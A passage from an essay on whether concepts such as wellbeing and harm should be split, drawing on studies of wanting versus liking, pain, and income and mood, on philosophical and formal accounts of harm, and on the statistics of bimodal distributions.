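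In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any pleasure or detectable change in the heart. The users said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they were trying them equally, but they kept pressing the one for cocaine. "Wanting" guided their choice without any felt pleasure, and apparently without a conscious desire for the option they chose.

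Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking" and also from ordinary wanting, which he calls cognitive wanting, a desire for a goal based on what a person remembers and expects. The two kinds of wanting normally work together, and "wanting" makes a considered desire urgent. But in addiction, a person can sincerely want to quit while feeling an intense pull towards the drug. The everyday idea of getting what one wants covers enjoyment, urge and considered desire, and the experiments give reasons to distinguish all three.

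### Two parts of pain

Pain also has at least two parts, how strong it is and how much it bothers the person who has it. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues separated them with hypnosis. Volunteers kept a hand in painfully hot water (47 °C) while a hypnotist suggested that the sensation was becoming more or less unpleasant. Their ratings of unpleasantness changed accordingly, but their ratings of intensity stayed about the same.

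Volunteers under hypnosis might say what the hypnotist wants to hear, but Rainville's team also scanned their brains. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose and fell with unpleasantness. Activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and where on the body it occurs, did not. The same laboratory later used suggestions about the pain's intensity. Those suggestions changed its unpleasantness too, so hypnosis had changed unpleasantness without changing intensity, but not the reverse.

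In 1999, Markus Ploner and colleagues described a stroke patient who came closer to feeling the unpleasantness of pain without its sensory qualities. When they applied painful laser pulses to his left hand, he reported a clearly unpleasant feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. He could not say whether it was hot, sharp or anything else.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, seem to have the opposite problem. They recognise that a pinprick hurts, but they do not pull away, and some smile or offer the other hand. They may have kept the sensation of pain and lost its unpleasantness. But some also ignore threats, such as a raised fist, and the philosopher Colin Klein thinks people with asymbolia have stopped caring about their bodies in general, in which case the pain itself could be normal. Asymbolia shows that a person can feel pain without minding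 it, but it is less clear evidence that unpleasantness is a separate component of pain.

How bad a pain is for the patient seems to depend on how unpleasant it is. Its intensity is still useful to know, because a patient who feels a burn but does not mind it can lose the hand.

### Pain as it happens and pain as people remember it

The pain people feel from moment to moment can also differ from the pain they remember. In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, 154 patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The procedures lasted from four minutes to over an hour. Afterwards the patients rated their total pain. These ratings depended mainly on the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure had lasted.

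If memory averages the worst moment and the last, a person can have more pain but remember it as less bad. Suppose one patient reports pain of 2, 4, 6 and 8 over four minutes, and another reports the same four ratings, then 5, 3 and 1 over three more minutes. The ratings add up to 20 for the first patient and 29 for the second, but the first remembers the pain as an 8 and the second as a 4.5.

Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this on 682 patients in a trial published in 2003. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients rated the pain in the last moments of the procedure at 1.7 on average, against 2.5 for the others. They also remembered the whole procedure as somewhat less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9, and were slightly more likely to come back for another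 colonoscopy in the following years.

Patients' memories here are clearly wrong about how much pain there was, but less clearly wrong about how bad the experience was for them. A patient who goes home less shaken, and who returns for an examination that may find a cancer early, has benefited in a way that the minute-by-minute ratings don't measure.

### Income, mood and the ladder

Researchers who study whole lives can similarly ask people how they feel at particular times or ask them to evaluate their lives. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton compared the two in more than 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans. To evaluate their lives, people placed themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. To report their mood, they answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt happy, worried or sad.

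People with higher incomes placed themselves higher on the ladder, across the whole range of incomes. Mood also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys satisfaction with life but not happiness.

The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in 2021. He used a phone app to ask roughly 33,000 working Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Mood and satisfaction with life both kept rising with income well above $75,000.

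Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral partner, and published the result in 2023. Mood levelled off at an income of around $100,000, but only among about the unhappiest fifth of people. Among the rest it kept rising, and for the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. This had not shown up in 2010 because the questions were yes-or-no. Most people already said they had been happy the day before, so their answers could not show whether more money made them happier still. The questions were better at measuring unhappiness.

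The best-known gap between mood and life evaluation was therefore largely due to a flaw in the measure, much as an easy memory test can hide damage. Mood and life evaluation may still be distinct. In the 2010 data, income and education predicted life evaluation better than they predicted mood, while loneliness, ill health and caring for a relative were stronger predictors of mood.

### A man who wants what he no longer enjoys

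Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, following Derek Parfit. Hedonism counts pleasure as good for a person and pain as bad. On desire-fulfilment theories, getting what one wants is good for a person. Some versions count every desire, while others count only those a well-informed person would have. Objective list theories name several goods that benefit people whether or not they want them. Guy Fletcher's list, for example, contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

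Suppose Paul has used cocaine for ten years. It no longer gives him any pleasure, and he has decided to stop. One evening he passes the street where he used to buy it and feels an overwhelming urge to take some. If one more dose would not damage his health, would it be good for him to get it?

| What counts as good for Paul | Verdict on the dose |
|---|---|
| pleasure | no benefit, except some relief if the urge is unpleasant |
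| satisfying his strongest urge | a large benefit |
| satisfying his considered desires | a loss, because he wants to stop |
| a list such as Fletcher's | no benefit, and perhaps a loss of self-respect |

The second and third rows are both versions of the desire theory, but they conflict completely. Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, use a heroin addict's desire for his next fix as an objection to that theory, since nobody thinks satisfying this desire is good for him. Using Berridge's distinction, the theory's defenders can reply that the addict's "wanting" was never the kind of desire they had in mind. But they then need to explain how to treat ordinary desires, such as wanting dinner, that mix an urge with a considered goal.

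Suppose that Paul could have one of two imaginary treatments. One would remove the urge, and the other would make cocaine enjoyable again. On reflection, he wants the first. A hedonist has to take the second seriously, at least before considering Paul's health and money. The reverse problem arises with a patient with Parkinson's disease who would enjoy a milkshake but feels no inclination to fetch one. The milkshake would be good for him according to hedonism, but not according to a theory that counts only present desires, because he has no desire for it to satisfy. A person or machine told to promote these men's wellbeing would need to know whether that means giving them pleasure, satisfying their present desires, or satisfying the desires they have on reflection.

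These disagreements are older than the experiments. Philosophers had distinguished pleasure from desire long before anyone measured dopamine, somewhat as Chinese traders had distinguished the two jades before Damour. The experiments showed that a person can have one without the other, toward the same thing, for years. A theory of wellbeing cannot dismiss such people as an implausible thought experiment.

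### Masha on the ice

These results divide some of the things people look at when they judge wellbeing. Philosophers disagree about whether "wellbeing" itself stands for several things. Monists think every correct use of the word refers to the same thing, while pluralists think there are several concepts of wellbeing, each legitimate in its own setting.

The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, came to pluralism through psychologists' dispute over momentary feelings and life satisfaction. She decided that the two sides were studying different phenomena, so better measurement would not settle which was right. Her view, contextualism, is that the meaning of "wellbeing" depends partly on who is asking and why.

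Alexandrova's main example is a pregnant woman called Masha, who falls on the ice. A stranger asks how she is doing, and is satisfied once he knows that she is not badly hurt and can get home. Over dinner a close friend asks the same question, hears about her abandoned doctorate and her partner's insecure job, and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker checks whether she has savings and people to help with the baby, and concludes that she is doing well. Alexandrova infers that the goods that count towards doing well vary with the setting, and so does how much of them someone needs.

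Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, doubts that the stranger is asking about wellbeing, since "How are you doing?" and "okay" are all-purpose phrases. She thinks he wants to know whether Masha needs help to avoid some serious harm, because such help is all strangers owe one another. On this reading, Masha's "okay" releases him from the obligation.

Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, accepts that the threshold for doing well varies with context. Someone recovering in hospital from a bad accident can be "doing really well" by a standard that would be absurd in ordinary circumstances. But he denies that the goods that make up wellbeing also vary. On his view, the stranger and the friend are talking about different aspects of Masha's wellbeing, and the social worker is talking loosely about means to it. Fletcher compares the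 social worker to an electrician who checks the wiring and reports that a flat is safe. If somebody points out other dangers, the electrician will explain that the report covered only the wiring.

Fletcher also argues that if contextualism were true, people would constantly talk past one another. If the stranger says, "Masha is doing ok," and the friend has a different property in mind, she should be able to answer, "Yes. And Masha is not doing ok." Nobody would say that; she would say no, and the stranger would explain that he meant physically.

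This is weaker evidence than it seems. "Tall" is Fletcher's own example of a word whose standard changes with the setting. A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, yet "Yes, and he is not tall" is just as strange a reply to "He is tall." Speakers expect one another to keep to a single standard within a conversation. The friend's reply sounds strange because it breaks that expectation, and it would sound strange whether or not the two standards counted the same goods.

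Östlund (2024), in *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, answers the charge differently. Hedonists and desire theorists already describe wellbeing in incompatible terms, and nobody accuses them of discussing different subjects. They share the aim of saying what makes something good for a person. Contextualists can share that kind of aim while giving different answers for, say, young children and the elderly.

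Östlund also distinguishes contextualism from Fletcher's view. If all the goods are aspects of one thing, somebody could in principle write a complete list of them, and every context would use part of it. A contextualist allows the standard for one context to include goods A and B and the standard for another to include C and D, without a complete list that both draw on.

The philosopher Steve Campbell argues for pluralism about wellbeing because people's ideas about benefit conflict. When people punish or reward someone, they intend that person to feel it, which ties wellbeing to the person's own attitudes. Yet people can also pity a neighbour for being a liar even if she is proud of how well she lies. Fletcher replies that a reward need not be felt. If a benefactor paid a parking ticket that a driver had received by mistake, the driver would be better off even if she never learned of it.

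### The nurse, the planner and the engine

Mitchell and Alexandrova argue for pluralism from scientific practice. Researchers measure happiness by asking people how they feel at random moments, life satisfaction with questionnaires, and preference satisfaction with income and spending figures. Others measure flourishing or quality of life. A nurse caring for dying patients and a planner designing a city both want to know about people's wellbeing, but the nurse would learn nothing useful about a patient from questions about parks and sports facilities.

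They worry that scientists are abandoning this variety for convenience. A single question about life satisfaction fits easily into a large survey and yields one number. Economists of happiness then estimate equations of the form

$$W_{it} = \alpha + \beta x_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $W_{it}$ is the wellbeing that person $i$ reports at time $t$, $x_{it}$ stands for circumstances such as income and employment, $\beta$ for how strongly each goes with wellbeing, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{it}$ covers error and everything unobserved. Economists used this approach to weigh the costs and benefits of ending Britain's Covid lockdown. The equation needs a single quantity on the left, so whoever uses it has to decide beforehand which successor, or which mixture of them, to call wellbeing.

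Mitchell and Alexandrova defend conceptual pluralism, the view that no single essence is common to all uses of the word "wellbeing". They distinguish it from constitutive pluralism, which a monist can accept because it is only the view that wellbeing has several ingredients. They keep a very general concept of wellbeing, roughly how someone is faring, but think it is too thin for judging in practice who is doing well. They admit that their view differs little from a list theory that lets the goods vary with the context.

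Miller (2022) argues in *Well-being Monism Defended* that one theory can accommodate all these uses. She relies on Bishop's *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (2012), which holds that a person is well when her feelings, attitudes, character and successes form a network that keeps itself going. For example, good moods might make someone friendlier, her friends might help her succeed, and success might lift her mood. On this view, different questionnaires measure different parts of the same network.

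Bishop, in *Feelin' Groovy*, compares such a network to a running engine, and counts the network as stronger the better it survives hard times. He says a person can also have just a fragment of one, like Sam, who has no working network but whose life goes better because he has a good friend.

Bishop's network theory explains better than its rivals why the everyday signs of wellbeing usually agree, since each part of the network helps to produce the others. It is less helpful when the signs disagree. It is also a theory of things going well, and Miller notes that Bishop does not defend a matching theory of things going badly, though he suggests that some cases involve vicious networks. It is hard to see how the theory would compare the two colonoscopy patients, because a few minutes of extra pain may not affect either patient's network.

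### Different concepts or different evidence

When two measures of wellbeing disagree, at least one may be inaccurate, or they may be measuring different things. If two thermometers in the same bath give different readings, at least one is wrong. But a thermometer and a gas meter can both be accurate and still differ on which of two baths is "hotter", because temperature and heat are different quantities. The way to tell which is happening with measures of wellbeing is to improve them and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

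In the income studies, a better scale narrowed the gap between mood and life evaluation, because it showed mood rising with income for most people, as life evaluation did. Better measurement would not close the gap in the colonoscopy studies, where perfect minute-by-minute ratings and a perfect record of what patients remembered would still rank the two procedures differently. Similarly, a more exact count of how much rats eat would still not measure how much they enjoy the food.

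Mitchell and Alexandrova say that a weak correlation between two measures need not make either invalid, because they may measure different concepts. That is true, but on its own this argument could be used to defend any bad questionnaire. A measure should be treated separately if it also predicts something the other does not. Remembered pain may meet this condition, since a few more patients returned in the trial that made their memories of pain milder. The case for "wanting" is clearer, because it predicts relapse in people who expect no pleasure from the drug.

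Passing the test shows that there are two quantities, but not that there are two concepts of wellbeing. A field's length and width are different quantities, and both contribute to its area. Fletcher can say that felt pain and remembered pain likewise contribute to one overall level of wellbeing. But while we know how to calculate area from length and width, there is no agreed rule for combining three extra minutes of mild pain with a better memory of the whole procedure. The experiments cannot provide this rule, because they measure each procedure's effects on the patient, not how much each effect should count.

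A contextualist would say no such rule is needed. A clinic that wants patients to return for screening can use remembered pain, and one comparing sedatives can use ratings made at the time. This works for clinics but does not help a patient who asks which procedure would be better for her, all things considered, and her question makes sense even if it has no exact answer.

Hawkins gives a practical reason to keep asking about wellbeing in general. Social workers look at money and support because mothers who lack them tend to fare worse. If social workers used "wellbeing" to mean only money and support, they could not point out that a mother who has both is miserable. The general concept lets people criticise the checklist. Gavran Miloš extends the argument to the whole of philosophy and concludes that there must be a single theory of wellbeing that responds to context. That goes further than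 the argument supports, because people may need a general concept to notice what a checklist has missed even if it does not settle how to weigh a shorter procedure against a milder memory.

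## Harm and moral judgement

Two people can agree about how well someone's life is going and still disagree about whether an event harmed her. Most definitions of harm involve a comparison. On the standard one, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A fall on the ice harms a man who breaks his leg, because otherwise he would have walked home uninjured. This definition works with any theory of wellbeing. It also explains how a painless death can harm someone, since she loses the good years she would have had.

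Medicine, political philosophy and law all rely on the word "harm". Doctors promise to do no harm, and John Stuart Mill held, roughly, that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, found more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

### The cannonball, the golf clubs and the sick child

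The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack, Batman would have died at almost the same moment, so on the standard account the heart attack did not harm him. Bradley thinks it clearly did. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage.

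In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg give a similar case in which nobody dies. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. On the standard account the Joker did no harm, because Batman would otherwise have been worse off. The case favours a causal account, on which an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state.

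Withheld benefits cause the opposite problem. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the standard account the decision harmed him, though Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. A causal account gives the same result as Bradley's view if it defines a bad state as being worse off than before. But that version gives the wrong answer when someone was about to improve. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness until his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He is no worse off than he was before the drug, yet she has obviously harmed him.

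It is harder still to say whether creating someone can harm them. Suppose a woman has a child whose life is good overall but who dies of a disease at the age of ten. He would not have been better off if she had not had him, because he would not have existed. Many people still think there was some reason against having him. Gardner (2014) says that a solution must either account for this reason, which has something to do with the child's own wellbeing, or explain the intuition away. A causal account of harm can point to the disease, which is bad for him and which he has only because she created him. But this account implies that all parents harm their children in some respect, since everyone falls ill at some point.

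Each column below is one account's test for harm.

| | Would he have been better off without it? | Is he worse off than before? | Does it put him in a state that is bad in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear gas in one eye instead of two | no | yes | yes |
| Keeping the golf clubs | yes | no | no |
| Creating a child who falls ill | no | no | yes |
| Stopping a recovery | yes | no | yes |
| Killing someone painlessly | yes | disputed | no |

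The last test works well until the final row, where it implies that a painless killing is harmless. Philosophers have tried other tests, including Seana Shiffrin's, which Rabenberg discusses in *Harm*. Under her test, a person is harmed if she is in a state that seriously conflicts with her will.

The most promising causal account combines causation with the standard comparison. On this view, an event harms someone if it causes a state that she would have been better off not being in. Johansson and Risberg reply with an example in which a hundred fans queue to cure Batman of a disease. The first ninety-nine have identical pills, and the last has one that also tastes of strawberries. The first fan cures him, which leaves him moderately well off. They argue that if he had not been at exactly that level, he would have got the strawberry pill and been slightly better off, so on this view the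 cure is a harm. A defender could answer that he would more likely have stayed ill because the pill failed, which seems fair given how contrived the example is.

### Bradley's proposal

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Bradley argued that no existing account of harm does everything people ask of the concept. An account should match clear judgements about cases, identify what all harms have in common, and explain why people have reason to avoid harm. It should also cover earthquakes as well as actions, and should not depend on whether anybody did wrong. Bradley suspected that part of the trouble was that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it wrong. He concluded that harm was "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should "go the way of phlogiston".

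The standard account can fail even as a guide to choice, as an example from Johansson and Risberg shows. Batman has to press one of four buttons, which would leave him at wellbeing levels of, say, 10, 9, 2 and 1. If he had not pressed the second button, he would have pressed the first, and if he had not pressed the third, he would have pressed the fourth. On the standard account, pressing the second button harms him, because he would otherwise have had 10. Pressing the third does not, because he would otherwise have had 1. If people have some reason to prefer a harmless option to a harmful one, Batman has some reason to choose 2 over 9, which is absurd.

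Bradley's proposal is closer to what doctors did with "dropsy" than to what chemists did with phlogiston. Chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist, but Bradley does not deny that people lose legs, jobs and years of life, or that there are reasons not to cause such losses. He wants ethicists to state those reasons in other terms, which Ramsey calls category dissolution. A surgeon who gave up the word "harm" could still say that an operation will hurt, that it may kill the patient, or that it will leave her worse off than doing nothing would.

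### Keeping a single account

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the standard account against Bradley's cases. In his version of the golf-club story, the Joker talks Batman into keeping the clubs. Hanna thinks the Joker harms Robin a little by preventing him from getting a benefit. The Joker does this only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. People may resist this conclusion because the Joker means ill and Batman doesn't. Justin Klocksiem, who also defended the standard account in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), thinks it matters how easily the better outcome could have happened. If Batman was never likely to go through with the gift, keeping the clubs merely fails to benefit Robin.

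Hanna responds to the heart attack case by distinguishing harm in some respect from harm overall. Surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits her overall if it saves her life. The heart attack harms Batman in some respects but not overall, since he was about to die anyway. This seems right, because if Batman had known about the cannonball, he would have had little reason to care which of the two killed him, unless one hurt more.

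Hanna has more trouble with an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Knight chokes Phil in a rage, but would have dismembered him if he had not been taking anger management classes. On the standard account, the choking benefits Phil. Hanna accepts this if Knight could not control himself. If Knight acted freely, Hanna compares the choking with what would have happened had Knight not tried to hurt Phil at all. He therefore has one rule for mere events and another for free acts, though he says he could word them as a single rule. Knight meant both to hurt Phil and to restrain himself, so applying the rule for free acts also requires deciding which intention was more fundamental.

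In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme argues that the standard account has problems because it applies the same test to every act. He thinks situations raise questions about what is good for a person, and that only some acts are directly relevant to answering them.

Johansson and Risberg keep a single account of harm by making it very general. They say that to harm someone is to affect her wellbeing adversely. They do not define "adversely affect", but they think people understand it well enough from other uses, such as a stock market crash adversely affecting an economy. The Joker's tear gas adversely affects Batman's wellbeing, whatever else the Joker would have done. It is unclear whether keeping the golf clubs adversely affects Robin's wellbeing, and they count this in the account's favour because it is also unclear whether keeping them harms him.

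They also have good replies to Bradley's argument. He complains that the standard account counts too many things as harms. They reply that defining harm as several things joined by "or" would not help, since adding alternatives to a definition can only make it cover more. They add that murderers can poison people or push them out of aeroplanes, and nobody concludes from this that "murder" is a mix of unrelated things.

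But the several accounts of harm reappear when Johansson and Risberg ask what makes it true that an event adversely affects someone. They suspect that it is sometimes what the event caused, sometimes what would otherwise have happened, and sometimes something else. Their definition may well be correct about what the word means, but it gives little help to anyone deciding a disputed case, because they need to know which of these facts to look for.

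### Accepting several

Other philosophers accept more than one standard of harm. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, counts both a loss of wellbeing and the presence of something bad as harm. On this account, the boy whose mother stops his recovery is harmed because he still has symptoms, even though he has lost nothing. Unruh argues that the two parts form a unified account.

Norcross goes further, holding that an act is better than some alternatives and worse than others, and that the conversation determines which alternative people have in mind when they call it harmful. On his view, choking Phil was worse for him than leaving him alone and better than dismembering him, and there is no further fact about whether it really harmed him. In *Some Acts Really Harm*, Eggleston (2025) defends the standard account against this view. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025)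 replies that Eggleston describes the view using an ambiguous phrase, "I called the act a harming", and that the ambiguity matters for the view.

Norcross claims that whether an act is harmful depends on which alternative people compare it with. Johansson and Risberg object that "harm" does not behave like "tall", whose standard changes with the group being discussed. A mosquito bite is still harmful when people are talking about deaths. This shows that how severe something must be to count as harm does not vary with the conversation, but it does not count against Norcross's view. Nearly everyone compares a bite with no bite, so his view predicts no change in this case.

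### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The choice between accounts has practical consequences once someone has to calculate harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the standard account into a formula for programs that make decisions such as choosing drug doses. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The recovery rate for treatment 1 is

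$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

which is the same as for treatment 2. To measure harm, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with the outcome under a default action, which here is no treatment. If treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would have died, a hundred patients divide as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
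| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

The second row is the harm, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 per patient for treatment 2. The third row is the benefit. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a program that only maximises survival has no preference between them. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived. They let a program share this preference by giving it the score

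$$V = U - \lambda h$$

where $U$ is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if she dies, $h$ is the harm, and $\lambda$ is the extra weight given to harm. If $\lambda$ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

This extra weight can make the program choose the treatment that saves fewer people. Suppose treatment 2 improved, so that it cured 86 per cent of patients and killed 14 per cent. It would save sixty more people in every thousand than treatment 1, but it would score only 0.79, so the program would still choose treatment 1. People who think killing is worse than failing to save may accept this, but to use the formula they would have to put a number on how much worse it is.

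Researchers could not tell the two treatments apart from an ordinary trial, which would show that half of patients recover without treatment and 80 per cent recover with either drug. Given those figures, anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of all patients could die because of the drug when they would have lived without it. The trial cannot narrow that range because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. To find out who would have lived without treatment, researchers need to know how the drug and the disease work.

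### Counting the same patients again

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for her than the default
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one

They call it strict harm if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out even worse.

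Their test for causation deals with preemption by holding some facts fixed while one imagines the alternative. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If one keeps that fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The default level explains why Batman's decision about the golf clubs did not harm Robin, who had no particular reason to expect any. It would have harmed him if he were Batman's caddie and had received a new set every season. Similarly, they think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in European countries where waiters do not expect one.

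This definition gives a different count for treatment 2. If the drug kills before the disease can, it kills twenty patients in a hundred, and ten of them are in Batman's position, because the disease would have killed them later. The formula above counts only the other ten, but on the definition by Beckers and colleagues, with survival as the default, the drug harms all twenty. Richens and colleagues also have a more general formula that follows particular causal paths and can handle preemption, but Beckers and colleagues object that they don't explain how to choose the paths.

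The number of patients harmed also depends on which alternatives are included. If the doctor could have given treatment 2, then giving treatment 1 harms every patient who dies but would have been cured by treatment 2. If the two drugs' chances of working are independent, that is sixteen of the twenty who die. By this count, treatment 1 is nearly as harmful as treatment 2, although it harmed nobody when the only alternative was no treatment.

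Beckers and colleagues show the same thing with a self-driving car that cannot stop in time for a stationary car on a motorway. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, less badly than a collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says it should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right and alerting him was an option, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about whether alerting him was an option, which the definition does not settle.

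The two teams also differ over a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction in the patient. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula by Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, however ill the patient becomes. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor plainly harmed her. Richens and colleagues could get that result by using "no treatment" as the default. Much of the philosophers' disagreement has thus become a disagreement about which default to use. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for measuring the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice for measuring the harm done by negligence. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default and say that reasonable people can disagree about it. *Quantifying Harm*, a follow-up from 2022, extends the approach of Beckers and colleagues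 to how much harm an act does.

### Widows, fish and a dead dog

Philosophers test these accounts against their own judgements about cases, and such judgements may come from several sources. In *The Disunity of Morality* (2016), Sinnott-Armstrong argues that morality is like memory. Researchers made progress on memory after they stopped treating it as one thing, and he expects the same in the study of moral judgement. He had argued earlier, in *Is moral phenomenology unified?* (2008), that making a moral judgement does not feel the same across questions of harm, hierarchy, reciprocity and impurity. He thinks it does not even feel the same across different relations to harm. (Causing an injury and failing to prevent one are different relations to harm, for instance.)

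The comparison with memory is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker. Researchers divided memory because patients such as H.M. lost one ability and kept another. A difference in how two judgements feel does not show that a person could lose one and keep the other.

The psychologist Kurt Gray holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks people judge an act to be wrong to the extent that they see it as harming someone vulnerable, even when their judgement seems to be about purity or loyalty.

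In *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem*, Stich (2024) recounts an older dispute that began with the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who connected morality with justice, rights and welfare, including the avoidance of harm. Richard Shweder and colleagues reported that orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, thought it seriously immoral for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week, while people in Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed fish might lead the widow to have sex, which would make her husband's spirit suffer, so they did see a victim, as Gray would expect.

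Jonathan Haidt tried to write stories about acts that have no victim. In one, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Poorer Americans and people in a poor Brazilian city tended to call such acts morally wrong, even though they said that nobody was harmed. Gray can answer that people perceive harm intuitively and may not report it when asked. That is possible, but then "harm" in his theory includes a vague sense that there is a victim, as well as injuries to spirits. Even if his theory is true, moral judgements may have nothing to do with harm as Bradley or Richens would define it.

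Stich argues that the researchers also meant different things by "moral". Turiel asked whether an act would still be wrong in another place or if an authority allowed it. Shweder also asked how serious the act was, whether it was a sin and whether anyone should punish it. Turiel's group regards seriousness as irrelevant, because the people they tested thought wearing pyjamas to school was worse than stealing a pencil, yet the group classes only the theft as a moral matter. Haidt used a shortened version of Shweder's test, so his results do not directly contradict Turiel's.

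The psychologist Nick Haslam argues that concepts of particular harms, such as trauma, bullying and abuse, have widened over recent decades to include new kinds of case and milder ones. He calls this concept creep. "Trauma", for example, once meant a bodily wound. This is evidence about these related words more than about "harm" itself, and a category can widen without splitting. But Taylor and Vickers say that a word usually comes to have several uses by being stretched to neighbouring cases.

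### Can a category split without a discovery?

Damour had to analyse a green stone to learn that it was a different mineral from the white one, and Koch had to find a bacillus. The example of Batman's golf clubs needs no such investigation, because whoever tells the story supplies all the facts. Doubts about the concept of harm come mostly from comparing what people say about such stories. No laboratory result could show Hanna that Bradley is right, so philosophers are less likely to agree on a single set of concepts to replace "harm" than mineralogists were to agree on replacements for "jade".

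The category of harm could still be split for practical reasons. Endocrinologists renamed diabetes insipidus for patients' safety, without any new discovery, and chemists keep several definitions of "acid" because they are useful. People who assess medical treatments, decide lawsuits or regulate self-driving cars could likewise settle on different measures of harm and keep "harm" as the general term.

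In ordinary life, people have little reason to distinguish between tests for harm, because the tests usually agree. Someone who breaks a leg is worse off than before, worse off than he would have been, and in pain. Few people encounter a case where a second cause would have done the same damage, but such cases are common in medicine. Many of the patients a drug kills are already seriously ill, and some would have died without it. Anyone who reports how many people the drug harmed has to decide whether to include those who would have died anyway.

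## When a better learner splits a category

Damour's analyses, Himsworth's test and Benzer's viruses each revealed a difference that earlier methods were too coarse to detect. The mathematics of measurement and learning helps explain why better methods reveal such differences. It also gives some idea of what a superhuman learner would do to categories that people still treat as one. A superhuman learner is a hypothetical AI system that predicts and explains the world much better than human science does.

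### One hump or two

Suppose a dealer has a large pile of jade, half of it nephrite with a density near 2.95 grams per cubic centimetre and half jadeite with a density near 3.33. Her balance gives density readings whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A chart of the readings has a single hump centred on 3.14, though hardly any of the stones have that density. If she switches to a balance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the chart shows two narrow humps with nothing between them.

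Two equally common groups whose readings form bell curves of the same width produce two peaks only if

$$|\mu_1 - \mu_2| > 2\sigma$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the curves and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, trace this rule back to 1904 and give a short proof. A bell curve is shaped like a dome within one standard deviation of its centre and like the side of a bowl farther out. If the centres are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves are bowl-shaped at the midpoint between them, so their sum dips there. If the centres are closer than that, both curves are dome-shaped at the midpoint and their sum peaks there.

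The two jades are 0.38 apart, so the dealer's error has to be below 0.19 before a second peak appears. The dip between the peaks is very slight at first. It reaches about a third of the peaks' height when the centres are three standard deviations apart, which requires an error of about 0.13. The dealer could also keep the crude balance and weigh each stone several times. If the errors are independent, averaging three readings reduces the error to 0.17, just enough for two peaks.

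Even if somebody told her that the pile contained two minerals, she could not sort them well with the crude balance. If she called everything above 3.14 jadeite, she would misclassify about 26 per cent of the stones.

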